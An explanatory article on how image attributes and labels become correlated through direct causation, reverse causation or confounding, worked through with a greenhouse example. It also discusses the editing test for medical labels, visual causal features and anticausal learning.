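# Causal and merely correlated attributes in image datasets: direct causation, reverse causation and confounding

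## Three ways a label and an image attribute become correlated

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, each with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray, or "blond" or "not blond" for a portrait. Researchers use such datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that take in an image as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each point and output a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its probabilities fit the labels of the example images.

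An attribute is any property of an image or its scene that a person could name, such as snow on the ground, makeup on a face or a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. Attributes often correlate with labels, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The attribute may cause what the label records (direct causation), what the label records may cause the attribute (reverse causation), or a third factor, called a confounder, may cause both. Many machine-learning papers call the correlated attribute a confounder, but in causal inference the word means the common cause. Correlations can also arise by chance or through selection, where an image's probability of entering the dataset depends on both its attribute and its label.

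Direct causation, reverse causation and confounding can all produce exactly the same data. This is easy to check by hand with a small example that uses round numbers.

### One table of 1,000 photographs

Suppose someone takes a close-up photo of one leaf on each of 1,000 potted plants in a greenhouse. The label Y is 1 if the whole plant is wilting and 0 if not. The attribute A is 1 if the leaf has aphids (small sap-sucking insects) on it and 0 if not. "Label" can mean either the plant's true state or the annotation that a person, test or program recorded. Here every annotation is correct, so Y can stand for the plant's true state.

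| | Aphids (A=1) | No aphids (A=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilting (Y=1) | 410 | 90 | 500 |
| Not wilting (Y=0) | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Probabilities here are shares of photographs. The probability of a wilting plant, P(Y=1), is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5. The conditional probability P(Y=1|A=1), the probability that Y is 1 given that A is 1, uses only the photographs with aphids. Of those 500 plants, 410 are wilting, so it is 0.82. For clean leaves, it is 90 out of 500, or 0.18. If aphids and wilting were uncorrelated, about 250 plants would have both (half of the 500 with aphids), but the table has 410.

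P(A=1|Y=1) is also 0.82. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show whether A causes Y or Y causes A. We also assume that these shares would hold in a million photographs, so chance doesn't explain the correlation.

### Three graphs behind it

Such a table could have several explanations. Aphids may drain the sap and make the plant wilt. A wilting plant may attract aphids because it is vulnerable. Or some plants may stand on a hot bench, where the heat both wilts them and helps aphids breed.

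A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The aphids-first story is A→Y, the wilting-first story is Y→A, and the hot-bench story is A←C→Y, where C is 1 for a hot bench and 0 for a cool one. C is also a latent factor, a variable that helped produce the picture but that the pixels do not give directly. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) describes whole datasets in these terms. The latent factors come first, the camera turns them into an image, and the labeler turns some of them into a label. In medicine, a latent factor might be a pathogen that shapes the scan and that a laboratory test can reveal. The test result may decide the diagnosis, yet the dataset may not include it.

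Whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables are in the graph. Mayo-Wilson's (2015) teaching slides, *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, give the example of a light switch, which is a direct cause of the bulb's state in a graph with only a switch and a bulb. If the graph also includes the electrical circuit, the switch is no longer a direct cause, because flipping it while the circuit is held closed doesn't change the bulb. So A→Y allows any number of unnamed steps between the aphid and the drooping stem. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct effect at all.

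Each of the graphs gives the greenhouse table once the right numbers go in.

- **A→Y.** Half the plants get aphids. A plant with aphids wilts with probability 0.82, and a plant without them with probability 0.18. Both together: 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, or 410 photographs. Aphids without wilting: 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, or 90.
- **Y→A.** Half the plants wilt. A wilting plant gets aphids with probability 0.82, and an upright one with probability 0.18. The sums are the same with the letters swapped.
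- **A←C→Y.** A fair coin decides whether a plant stands on the hot bench. A then equals C with probability 0.9, and Y equals C with probability 0.9, independently of A. On the hot bench, aphids and wilting occur together with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on the cool bench with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41. Aphids without wilting have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on either bench.

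In the hot-bench graph, "independently" means that once we know which bench a plant stands on, knowing whether it has aphids doesn't help us predict whether it is wilting, because C accounts for the whole correlation between the two.

### What "cause" means

The table contains only counts, so it doesn't define what the causal arrows mean. This field usually uses the interventionist definition, whose best-known advocates are the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Under this definition, A causes Y if changing A from outside, in the right way, would change Y or the probability of Y. A cause doesn't have to make its effect certain. If aphids raise the probability of wilting from 0.18 to 0.82, they are a cause of wilting, even though 90 plants with aphids have not wilted.

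The phrase "in the right way" is important in that definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but turning the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. If an experimenter checks the air pressure first and then turns the needle to match, the needle's position will still correlate with storms, and she may wrongly conclude that it causes them.

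Woodward and his fellow philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore put four conditions on an intervention. In the greenhouse they come to roughly this:

1. The experimenter alone decides whether a leaf has aphids, overriding whatever normally brings them.
2. She does not affect wilting by another route. Hosing the aphids off fails here, because the hose also waters the plant.
3. Nothing that affects wilting by another route influences her choice of plants. Infesting the driest pots is out, and tossing a coin for each pot is fine.
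4. The other causes of wilting stay as they were.

These conditions contain causal words, so they cannot reduce causation to something simpler. The encyclopedia argues that this circularity is not vicious. Checking the conditions requires knowing the experimenter's methods and other causes of wilting, but not whether aphids cause wilting.

The intervention is on the plant, not the photograph. Painting aphids into the image file changes the classifier's input but not the plant. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation* gives a similar example, in which a broken camera sensor changes the image but not the scene or the label.

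### Observing and intervening

Mayo-Wilson's slides introduce the difference with two questions. If Mary has blonde hair, how probable is it that she has blue eyes? If Suzy recently dyed her hair blonde, how probable is it that she has blue eyes? Mary's hair color is evidence about her ancestry, and therefore about her eye color. Suzy's hair is blonde because she dyed it, so its color doesn't provide the same evidence.

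Mary's case is P(Y|A), the probability of Y after observing A, and Suzy's is P(Y|do(A)), the probability of Y after someone sets A. The two differ more than the notation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that do(A=1) is not an event in the original probability space. In the greenhouse, no experimenter put aphids on the plants, so no subset of the 1,000 photographs shows plants treated that way.

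Researchers disagree about how much new machinery this requires. Pearl holds that statistics needs to add the do-operator to its language, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has called that kind of wrapping baffling. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, argue that ordinary probability is enough if one writes a single model covering both the observed world and the intervened-upon one, and states which mechanisms the two share. They see do() as useful shorthand for such a model. That seems right, but it does not make the problem easier, because someone still has to specify which mechanisms stay the same, and the table does not contain that information.

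The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives a short rule for calculating the effect of an intervention from a graph. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Intervening on a variable fixes its value and removes its factor from the product, leaving the other factors unchanged. On the graph, this means deleting the arrows that point into the variable.

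When A causes Y (A→Y), the joint distribution is P(A) × P(Y|A). Setting A=1 removes P(A) and keeps P(Y|A), so P(Y=1) becomes 0.82. Setting Y=1 removes P(Y|A) and leaves P(A=1) at 0.5, because changing whether a plant stands upright does not affect whether it has aphids.

When Y causes A (Y→A), the joint distribution is P(Y) × P(A|Y), and the results swap. Setting A=1 removes P(A|Y) from the product and leaves P(Y=1) at 0.5, while setting Y=1 gives P(A=1) = 0.82.

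Under A←C→Y, the joint distribution is P(C) × P(A|C) × P(Y|C). Setting A=1 removes only P(A|C). Each bench still has probability 0.5 and wilting still depends on the bench, so P(Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives P(A=1) = 0.5 after setting Y=1.

| Graph | P(Y=1) when one observes A=1 | P(Y=1) after do(A=1) | P(A=1) after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
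| Y→A | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| A←C→Y | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Observing A and setting A by intervention give the same probability of Y only under A→Y. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a common definition, under which the effect of A on Y is confounded whenever P(Y|A) and P(Y|do(A)) differ. This definition also counts Y→A as confounded (0.82 against 0.5), even though nothing causes both variables in that graph. A gap between the two probabilities therefore shows that the correlation is not simply the effect of A, but not that a common cause exists.

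A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In a simulated aspirin example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches, so headaches last longer at higher doses. Among people whose headaches started out about equally bad, however, headaches are shorter at higher doses. Assigning someone a higher dose also shortens the headache on average, so it would be a mistake to advise against aspirin because of the overall correlation.

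### What a classifier gets from the table

Suppose that aphids are the only thing in the leaf photographs that helps predict wilting. A successfully trained classifier then outputs 0.82 for a leaf with aphids and 0.18 for a clean one. These outputs are the same under A→Y, Y→A and A←C→Y, because the training data are the same. Adding a million photographs from the same greenhouse or using a larger model would not change this.

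The graphs imply different results when someone intervenes. If the gardener picks off every aphid by hand, which is do(A=0), wilting falls from 50% of plants to 18% under A→Y but stays at 50% under the other two graphs. The classifier now receives only clean leaves and outputs 0.18 for each, which is correct if A→Y is the true graph and far too low otherwise.

Experiments can therefore show which graph is correct when the photographs alone cannot. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a radiologist who looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for further tests. It is hard to establish from records of scans and referrals alone which causes the other, but data from two experiments, one that manipulates the scans and one that manipulates the referrals, might reveal it. The last two columns of the table above show the equivalent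 experiments for the greenhouse, and each graph has a different pair of results. Some methods, such as the one in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016), look for causal direction in subtler statistical patterns, but they rely on further assumptions.

People mostly draw the causal graph from what they know or assume about the world, and their assumptions differ. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) attributes the correlation between objects and their backgrounds to an unobserved confounder. It argues that a hand in the picture does not make the object a ladle, and that the two have no common effect that could explain the link, so unless the correlation is due to chance, something must cause both. But this argument also has to rule out the object causing the hand to appear, and a ladle seems a decent reason for a hand to be in the picture.

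*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) uses a quite different graph for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The graph links a class label to five attributes, including smiling and wearing lipstick, and the paper derives how do() on an attribute affects the label. The derivation assumes that every direct cause of the label is among the attributes and that the label causes none of them. These assumptions rule out Y→A, and a hidden C acting directly on the label, before any data are examined. Both papers' graphs may suit their purposes, but correlations alone could not have determined which graph to use.

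An explanation of a model shows what the model's output responds to, which is easy to mistake for what causes what in the world. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) thickened the eyeliner in photographs of eyes, and a classifier's predicted probability of low haemoglobin went up. This was probably because sex and age influence both makeup and haemoglobin; eyeliner does not cause anaemia.

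## Attributes that cause the label

An attribute can cause the state of the world that a label records, or it can cause an annotator to choose that label. If a town builds a road through a field, later photographs of the field will probably have cars in them, so the road causes the presence of cars that the label "car" records. When an annotator sees stripes in a picture and writes "zebra", the stripes cause the annotation. They did not make the animal a zebra and, if anything, are a result of its being one.

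Editing an image can change its annotation without changing what was in the scene. If someone paints stripes onto a horse in a photograph, the annotator may write "zebra", but the animal is still a horse. Similarly, painting a road into a photograph of an empty field does not put a car in the field. "A causes Y" is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether Y is the annotation or the state of the world, and whether A is changed in the scene or in the image file.

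This matters even when every annotation is correct, as in the greenhouse. Suppose a person had judged each plant from a photograph and never made a mistake. The annotation would match the plant's true state in all 1,000 cases, but retouching a photograph before the person judged it would have changed only the annotation.

Claims about the scene are hard to check, because testing them would mean changing the scene itself, for example by building a road. They mostly rest on what people know about traffic, although *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* tries to learn a statistical test for them. Claims about annotations are easier to check, because editing an image takes little effort.

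### The editing test

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its annotation by asking whether digitally editing the image before annotation could have changed the annotation. If it could, the image is the cause, and a model that predicts the annotation from the image is predicting an effect from its cause. This is called causal prediction. If the labelled state shaped the image instead, the model is predicting a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal prediction.

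Hand-drawn tumour outlines are a clear case of an image causing its annotation. To plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer, medical staff trace the tumour and nearby organs on an MRI scan. Changing the relevant pixels would change where they draw the outline, but redrawing the outline would not change the scan.

Whether a skin lesion's appearance causes its label depends on which label the dataset contains. A doctor who examines a lesion by eye typically grades it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", and an edited image could change that grade. A biopsy result comes from a laboratory that examines the tissue itself, so editing the image would not change it. Castro and colleagues treat the biopsy as a stand-in for the cancer, which causes the lesion's appearance. Predicting "malignant" from the same photograph is therefore causal prediction if the labels are the doctor's grades and anticausal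 prediction if they are biopsy results.

Doctors order a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, as Castro and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper. If a lesion had looked different, it might not have been biopsied, and it would then be missing from the dataset. Appearance can therefore affect which lesions are selected for the dataset, but it can't turn a benign result into a malignant one.

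It is much harder to tell whether the image causes the label when labels come from radiology reports. The radiologist reads the scan before writing the report, but may also have seen blood tests or other results, and these may have influenced the diagnosis more than the scan did. Whether the image causes the label could therefore differ from patient to patient. If someone had erased a shadow from the scan, one radiologist would have written "healthy", while another, relying on a blood test, would still have written "pneumonia". A dataset that keeps only the final diagnosis gives no way to tell these cases apart.

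The causal direction can be clear even when annotators use outside knowledge. An annotator who knows a tumour's grade may draw its boundary differently, so the disease also affects the outline through what the annotator knows. The task is still causal prediction because the outline depends on the image.

Castro and colleagues also raise the case of a very experienced expert whose image-based diagnoses are nearly identical to biopsy results. They leave open whether these labels could stand in for the disease itself, which would make the task anticausal, and comment that there may not always be a single correct answer. On the editing test alone, it seems fairly clear that the labels can't stand in for the disease, because retouching the image would change the expert's label but not the biopsy. The two labels are strongly correlated, so one is good evidence for the other on unedited images,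 but this doesn't mean they have the same causes.

A negative result on the test is less informative than a positive one. If editing the image could not have changed the label, the labelled state may have caused the image, or the two may share a common cause. The test also requires knowing how the label was produced, which can't be determined from the pixels. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, offers a similar rule based on data collection, in which the image causes the label if the image comes first and someone then produces the label based on it. Order alone is not enough, because a label from a biopsy can come after the photograph without being based on it.

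The same issue arises with text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies language tasks by whether a person wrote the target as an annotation after reading the text, or the target produced the text, as an unseen prompt would. Some tasks, including machine translation, typically mix both kinds of data, and often no one records which is which.

The causal direction affects what a model can learn. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy the annotators rather than to find the true anatomy. If the annotators habitually draw their outlines too wide, the model will too. They also argue that extra scans without outlines should be of little fundamental help, since the scans contain no information about how annotators draw. Their argument is theoretical, and they knew of no systematic experiments on it in medical imaging. They also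 use the causal direction to classify how data from two hospitals can differ.

### The visual cause

The editing test treats the image as a whole, so it doesn't identify which attribute causes the label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) presents a theory for identifying that attribute.

The variable T is 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 if not. The behaviour can belong to anything that responds to images, such as a person answering a question or a neuron firing above some rate. Hidden variables H describe the circumstances that produced the image I. Some of them may also affect T other than through the image, which makes them confounders.

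A visual manipulation, written man(I=i), replaces the current image with image i and leaves the hidden variables alone. This gives two probabilities to compare, each a sum over the possible values h of the confounders:

- P(T | I=i) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h | i)
- P(T | man(I=i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h)

They differ only in the last factor, because an image that an experimenter has put there is not evidence about the hidden variables.

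Whether an attribute is a cause also depends on the choice of T. Turning a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, but Chalupka and colleagues point out that seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

### Horizontal and vertical bars

The main example uses small black-and-white images. Two hidden variables, H1 and H2, are fair coin tosses. If H1 is 1, the image contains a vertical bar, and if H2 is 1, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour T becomes more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar, and also if H1 is 1. The vertical bar itself does not affect T.

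The paper leaves the probabilities open, so suppose that T occurs with these:

- 0.1 if H1 is 0 and there is no horizontal bar
- 0.6 if H1 is 0 and there is a horizontal bar
- 0.5 if H1 is 1 and there is no horizontal bar
- 0.9 if H1 is 1 and there is a horizontal bar

In images that nobody has manipulated, a vertical bar means that H1 is 1, so these four numbers are also the values of P(T=1 | I) for the four kinds of image. Manipulated images give no information about H1, which is 1 half the time whatever the experimenter draws. For any image with a horizontal bar, P(T=1 | man(I)) is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. For any image without one, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

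| Image | P(T=1) when one observes it | P(T=1) when an experimenter puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The middle column groups images with the same P(T | I), which gives four groups. Chalupka and colleagues call this the observational partition. The last column gives the causal partition, which groups images with the same P(T | man(I)) and has only two groups.

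The visual cause C is the variable that identifies an image's group in the causal partition. Here it is the presence of a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate S is the variable that distinguishes the observational groups within each causal group, and here it can be the presence of a vertical bar. A vertical bar is a good predictor of T, which occurs in 70% of images with one and 35% of images without one. But drawing vertical bars into images at random would leave T at its overall rate of 52.5%.

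Together, C and S contain everything in the image that helps predict T, and Chalupka and colleagues prove that no variable with lower Shannon entropy does. S can be slightly artificial, because the theory allows any numbering of the observational groups inside each causal group. S corresponds to something nameable, like a vertical bar, only if one chooses the numbering well.

An intervention on C has to change C without changing S. This can be difficult because both are functions of the same pixels. If C were the average brightness and S the presence of some shape, adding the shape might also change the brightness.

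C can also retain some non-causal correlation. In an example from the paper's appendix, the image is entirely black or entirely white, and a hidden variable affects both the image and T. Suppose the hidden variable is a fair coin that matches the colour (1 for white, 0 for black) 90% of the time. Suppose also that T has a probability of 0.2, plus 0.2 if the image is white and 0.4 if the coin is 1. T then occurs in 76% of observed white images and 24% of observed black ones. When an experimenter chooses the colour, T occurs in 60% of white images and 40% of black ones. Colour is the visual cause and S is empty, but most of the observed difference still comes from the confounder.

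### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, images with the same observational value also have the same causal value. The Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that this is almost always true. Among models of this form that produce a given observational partition, almost all have a causal partition that only merges the observational groups and never splits one. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly drawn probabilities would have zero probability of being one.

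Changing the 0.6 in the example to 0.5 creates an exception. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then have the same observational value, 0.5, and fall into one observational group. Their causal values are 0.30 and 0.70, so the causal partition splits that group.

Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally strongly correlated with T. With two fair coins, exact equality would require this coincidence, so the theorem can apply only if the correlations are approximately rather than exactly equal. Near-coincidences are also a practical worry, because distinguishing 0.50 from 0.51 takes a lot of data.

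The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. A researcher first sorts images into observational groups by how well they predict T, then manipulates one image from each group and measures the result. The result applies to the whole group, according to the theorem. The bar example requires manipulating only four images, although there may be millions of possible ones. The researcher can then train a neural network on the causal values.

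Chalupka and colleagues tried this on simulated images of bars with some random noise. They also trained a "manipulator", a program that makes the smallest edit it can find to switch the visual cause on or off. In each round, they tested the edited images on the simulated behaviour and added the results to the training data. The share of edits that failed to have the intended effect fell from almost 40% in the first round to about 6% by the twentieth, when the manipulator had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones. This confirms that the method works when the simulation is built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

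The other experiment used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. T was now a person's answer to a question such as whether an image contains a 7. In each round, programs edited 10,000 images to turn digits into other digits or into non-digits, and 200 paid online annotators judged the results, five per image. The failure rate fell over the rounds while the edits grew larger, because convincing a person that a 9 is a 0 requires changing whole strokes.

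Chalupka and colleagues call MNIST, like any standard vision dataset, "already causal data", since people assign the labels in an experimental setting. This is reasonable if the annotators see only the images, but not if they also see a caption or a patient's file, as with the radiology reports. Causal data are also not enough to make a network learn the visual cause, since in the early rounds its first edits fooled the network more often than people.

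### What the theory assumes

The theory excludes reverse causation by assuming that the value of T is determined after the image exists and that the image does not represent T in any way. Annotations usually satisfy both assumptions, because the annotator writes the label after seeing the image and the label doesn't appear in the image.

States of the world often satisfy neither. A melanoma, for example, exists before anyone photographs it. If T is the melanoma, no edit to the photograph can change it, so P(T | man(I=i)) equals P(T) for every image. All images then belong to a single causal group, which makes C a constant and puts everything in the image that helps predict cancer in S. The lesion's irregular border and a hospital's marker in the corner of the picture would both count as spurious correlates, even though the cancer produced the border but not the marker.

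Letting T be a later biopsy result and treating the cancer as a hidden variable would formally satisfy the assumptions, but the answer would be the same, because editing the photograph doesn't change the biopsy either. The theory works well for finding which attributes of a picture make people label it as they do, but it can't separate useful signs from irrelevant ones when the label records something the picture already shows.

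### Latent factors behind both image and label

*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* concludes that latent factors in a scene cause both the image and its label, and that neither causes the other. Its example is a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it at the same time. Distracting the photographer may produce a wrong label but doesn't change the picture, so the label doesn't cause the image. A broken camera sensor changes the picture but not the label, so the image doesn't cause the label.

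One account divides the factors that affect an image into semantic factors, such as an object's shape, which also affect the label, and variation factors, such as the background, which do not. The two groups may be correlated, since desks tend to stand in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but moving a desk into a bedroom does not turn it into a bed. In this account, an attribute causes the label only if it is a semantic factor.

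This description fits the photographer well, and also a laboratory test that detects a pathogen independently of the scan. It fits less well when an annotator sees only the finished picture, perhaps years later, because a broken sensor would then affect the label.

The paper replies that people who look at a picture perceive its semantic factors directly, such as the shape and position of each pen stroke, and derive the label from those. But this reply seems to use "semantic factor" in two senses. Retouching an image of a handwritten 9 into a 0 changes the strokes that the annotator perceives but not the strokes that the writer put on the paper. The label depends on the perceived strokes, which are a function of the pixels, much like the visual cause described by Chalupka and colleagues.

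A longer graph would keep both kinds of label: true state → semantic factors → image → annotation. The paper also considers this graph, but objects that it makes the true state and the annotation independent once the image is known. Knowing that the writer meant a 3 would then not help predict an annotator's label for the image. That independence seems correct for an annotator who sees only the image, but it is wrong for a labeler with other information, such as the photographer or a radiologist with a blood test. The choice between these graphs therefore depends on what information the labeler had.

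The paper's warning against treating the annotation as the true state is better supported. Adding random errors to a dataset's labels does not change the objects in the pictures, so the annotations do not cause the objects. The paper also points out that the true label is never observed, and that nobody can tell from the dataset alone which annotations are wrong.

### Human labels and nature's causes

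*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which two invented students, Eric and Irma, disagree about whether images cause their labels. Irma has heard the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf argue that recognising MNIST digits is anticausal, because the pixels are an effect of the concept in the writer's mind. Eric thinks that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels and the model is supposed to imitate that process.

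Schölkopf and Eric can both be right, because they mean different labels. Schölkopf's label is the digit the writer intended, and Eric's is the digit a reader sees. The two can differ when a scrawl could be a 3 or a 5. Later papers still choose one side without much comment. For example, *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats the digit label as the cause of the image. It also defines anticausal learning as predicting effects from causes, the reverse of the usual meaning. Its own task, predicting the digit from the image, is nevertheless anticausal in the usual sense.

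Eric adds that datasets often combine several people's judgements so that each image has close to one definite label. If annotators also label the same way everywhere, P(label | image) should stay the same across datasets. Irma infers that ordinary training has a great chance of succeeding on such labels, but Eric cautions that it could still have problems, for example with too little data. Irma also points out that some labels don't come from the image at all, such as a tumour biopsy paired with an X-ray. For those, P(label | image) may change between datasets.

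Eric's claim that P(label | image) stays the same needs one more condition, as the paper's Colored MNIST experiment shows. Arjovsky and colleagues used a program to label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Up to this point, the digit causes the label by construction. The program then chose each image's colour according to its final label. About 80% of the images labelled 1 were red in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% were red in the test set.

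An ordinarily trained network was right 87.4% of the time on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, because it relied mostly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues' method reached 66.9% on the test set, although *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that it can fail even on very simple problems. The labels depended on the digits, as Eric would want. But the program added the colour after setting the label, so the finished image also contained an effect of the label, which Chalupka and colleagues' assumptions rule out.

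## Attributes caused by what the label names

In reverse causation, what the label names causes the attribute. For example, a dog on a sunny lawn casts a shadow. If the dog walks away, the shadow goes too, but lighting up the shadow with a flash doesn't remove the dog. A classifier that uses the shadow to predict "dog" is predicting a cause from its effect.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this anticausal prediction. They concede that it may seem unnatural but find it everywhere in machine learning. Their example is the handwritten digit from Eric and Irma's dialogue, whose image is an effect of the writer's intention. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, describes photographs of cows and camels in the same way. The animal exists before the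 picture, and its shape and colour produce the pixels, which have no effect on the animal. Chaibub Neto sets aside the annotator, who may write "cow" because of the picture. Y here likewise means the state of the world rather than the annotation.

### The cause and the mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues separate the distribution of a cause, such as how common a disease is, from the mechanism that produces its effect. The mechanism is the probability of each effect given the cause, such as how lungs with and without the disease look on an X-ray. They assume the independence of cause and mechanism, which means that neither contains information about the other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this assumption plausible for mechanisms of nature, which work the same way whatever goes into them.

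The assumption usually fails in the backward direction. The probability of the cause given the effect depends on both the probability of the cause and the probability of the effect given the cause, so it changes whenever either of them does.

Suppose that wilting attracts aphids in the greenhouse (Y→A), so the mechanism is P(A|Y). There, 82% of wilting plants and 18% of upright ones have aphids. A second greenhouse has better watering, and only 10% of its plants wilt, but aphids infest wilting and upright plants at the same rates. The share of all plants with aphids is then 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.244. Of the plants with aphids, 0.082 / 0.244, or about 34%, are wilting. The classifier from the first greenhouse still outputs 0.82 for them, which is far too high.

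Schölkopf and colleagues keep P(A|Y), substitute the new P(Y) and recalculate P(Y|A) with Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. Under A→Y, if the second greenhouse simply had fewer aphids, this correction would be unnecessary, because P(Y|A) would be the mechanism and 0.82 would still be right.

The gardener can calculate the wilting rate p in the second greenhouse without labelling the new photographs. If 24.4% of them show aphids, then 0.82p + 0.18(1 − p) = 0.244, which gives p = 0.1. Under A→Y, the gardener could learn from the same count only that there are fewer aphids, not how often aphids make a plant wilt. The calculation assumes that P(A|Y) has not changed. If aphids had become rarer on wilting and upright plants alike, 24.4% of the photographs could show aphids even with half the plants still wilting.

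### Learning from unlabelled images

Unlabelled images from the same source as the labelled ones may also help, and training on both is called semi-supervised learning. Suppose photographs of melanomas and of harmless moles form two clusters, with few pictures in between. Thousands of photographs without a diagnosis would show where the gap lies, and a handful of biopsies would then be enough to tell which cluster is which. This can work because the disease affects how the pictures look, so the distribution of pictures contains traces of it. When the image causes the label, as with hand-drawn tumour outlines, the distribution contains no such traces, and Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is pointless in that case.

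They checked this against results that other researchers had already published:

- Of eight benchmark datasets, they classed one as causal. Unlabelled data did not significantly improve accuracy on that one but helped on most of the others.
- Of 26 further classification datasets, they classed three as causal. Unlabelled data did not significantly reduce errors on these, but did help on several of those they classed as anticausal or confounded.
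- Of 31 datasets with a numerical target, they classed seven as anticausal and nine as causal. Errors fell on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156), while the nine causal ones showed no significant change (p = 0.6523).

This evidence is limited. With seven datasets, a two-sided version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.0156, and a large p-value for nine datasets doesn't show that unlabelled data are useless for them. Schölkopf and colleagues, who call the analysis preliminary, also sorted the datasets by their own judgement and put anticausal and confounded ones in the same group.

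For medical images, Castro and colleagues conjecture that anticausal tasks are more likely to have the clusters that semi-supervised learning needs. They also cite a large comparison in which well-tuned models trained only on labelled data often did as well as semi-supervised ones or better, and in which unlabelled data could hurt performance if its class proportions differed from those of the labelled data. An anticausal task therefore makes it possible for semi-supervised learning to help, but doesn't guarantee it.

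The independence assumption can fail in medicine too. If a hospital starts a screening programme, it will find more cancers and find them earlier, when they are smaller. The share of patients with cancer and the typical appearance of a cancer would then change together.

### Parts, shadows and signs

Many of the best features for recognising something are its effects. A melanoma grows an irregular border. Air that leaks into the chest lets the lung shrink away from the chest wall, and the lung's edge shows on an X-ray as a thin line. In both cases, removing the disease would remove the sign, but editing the sign out of the image would not affect the disease.

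An object's parts are harder to classify. A dog doesn't cause its legs in the way that it causes its shadow, because the legs are part of the dog, and causal graphs work best with variables that one could in principle change separately. This problem mostly goes away if the attribute is "leg shapes in the picture", because a dog in front of the camera causes those shapes, and drawing them into the picture would not create a dog.

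An effect is a good feature when the thing the label names nearly always produces it and little else does, as with an elephant's trunk. Causes are often much harder to photograph. Strong sunlight can cause melanoma, but a close-up of a mole contains little information about childhood sunburns. If classifiers could use only causes of the label, they could not use the trunk or a melanoma's irregular border, and would often have almost nothing left to use.

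Yet many papers call these features "causal". *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, for instance, counts an object's shape among the factors that cause its label. As with the zebra's stripes, the shape does cause the label an annotator gives the object, but the shape is itself an effect of what the object is. In such papers, "causal" often seems to mean "relevant to what the object is", which is a useful idea but different from causation.

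### Core and spurious attributes in Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, define core attributes as visual features that are always part of the object's definition. They define spurious attributes as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it, such as a finger in a picture of a band aid. Their main definitions do not use the word "causal".

Their dataset builds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a neural network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because individual units in such networks often respond to things a person can name. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the network's prediction of that class. For each unit, five paid online workers saw the five images that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged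 whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

The workers judged 1,160 combinations of class and unit. By majority vote, 1,000 were core and 160 were spurious. Of the classes, 93 had at least one spurious attribute, and for three (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five attributes were spurious.

An earlier version of the instructions defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers called a dog's limbs spurious under this definition, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi then switched to asking what is part of the object, which made limbs core attributes.

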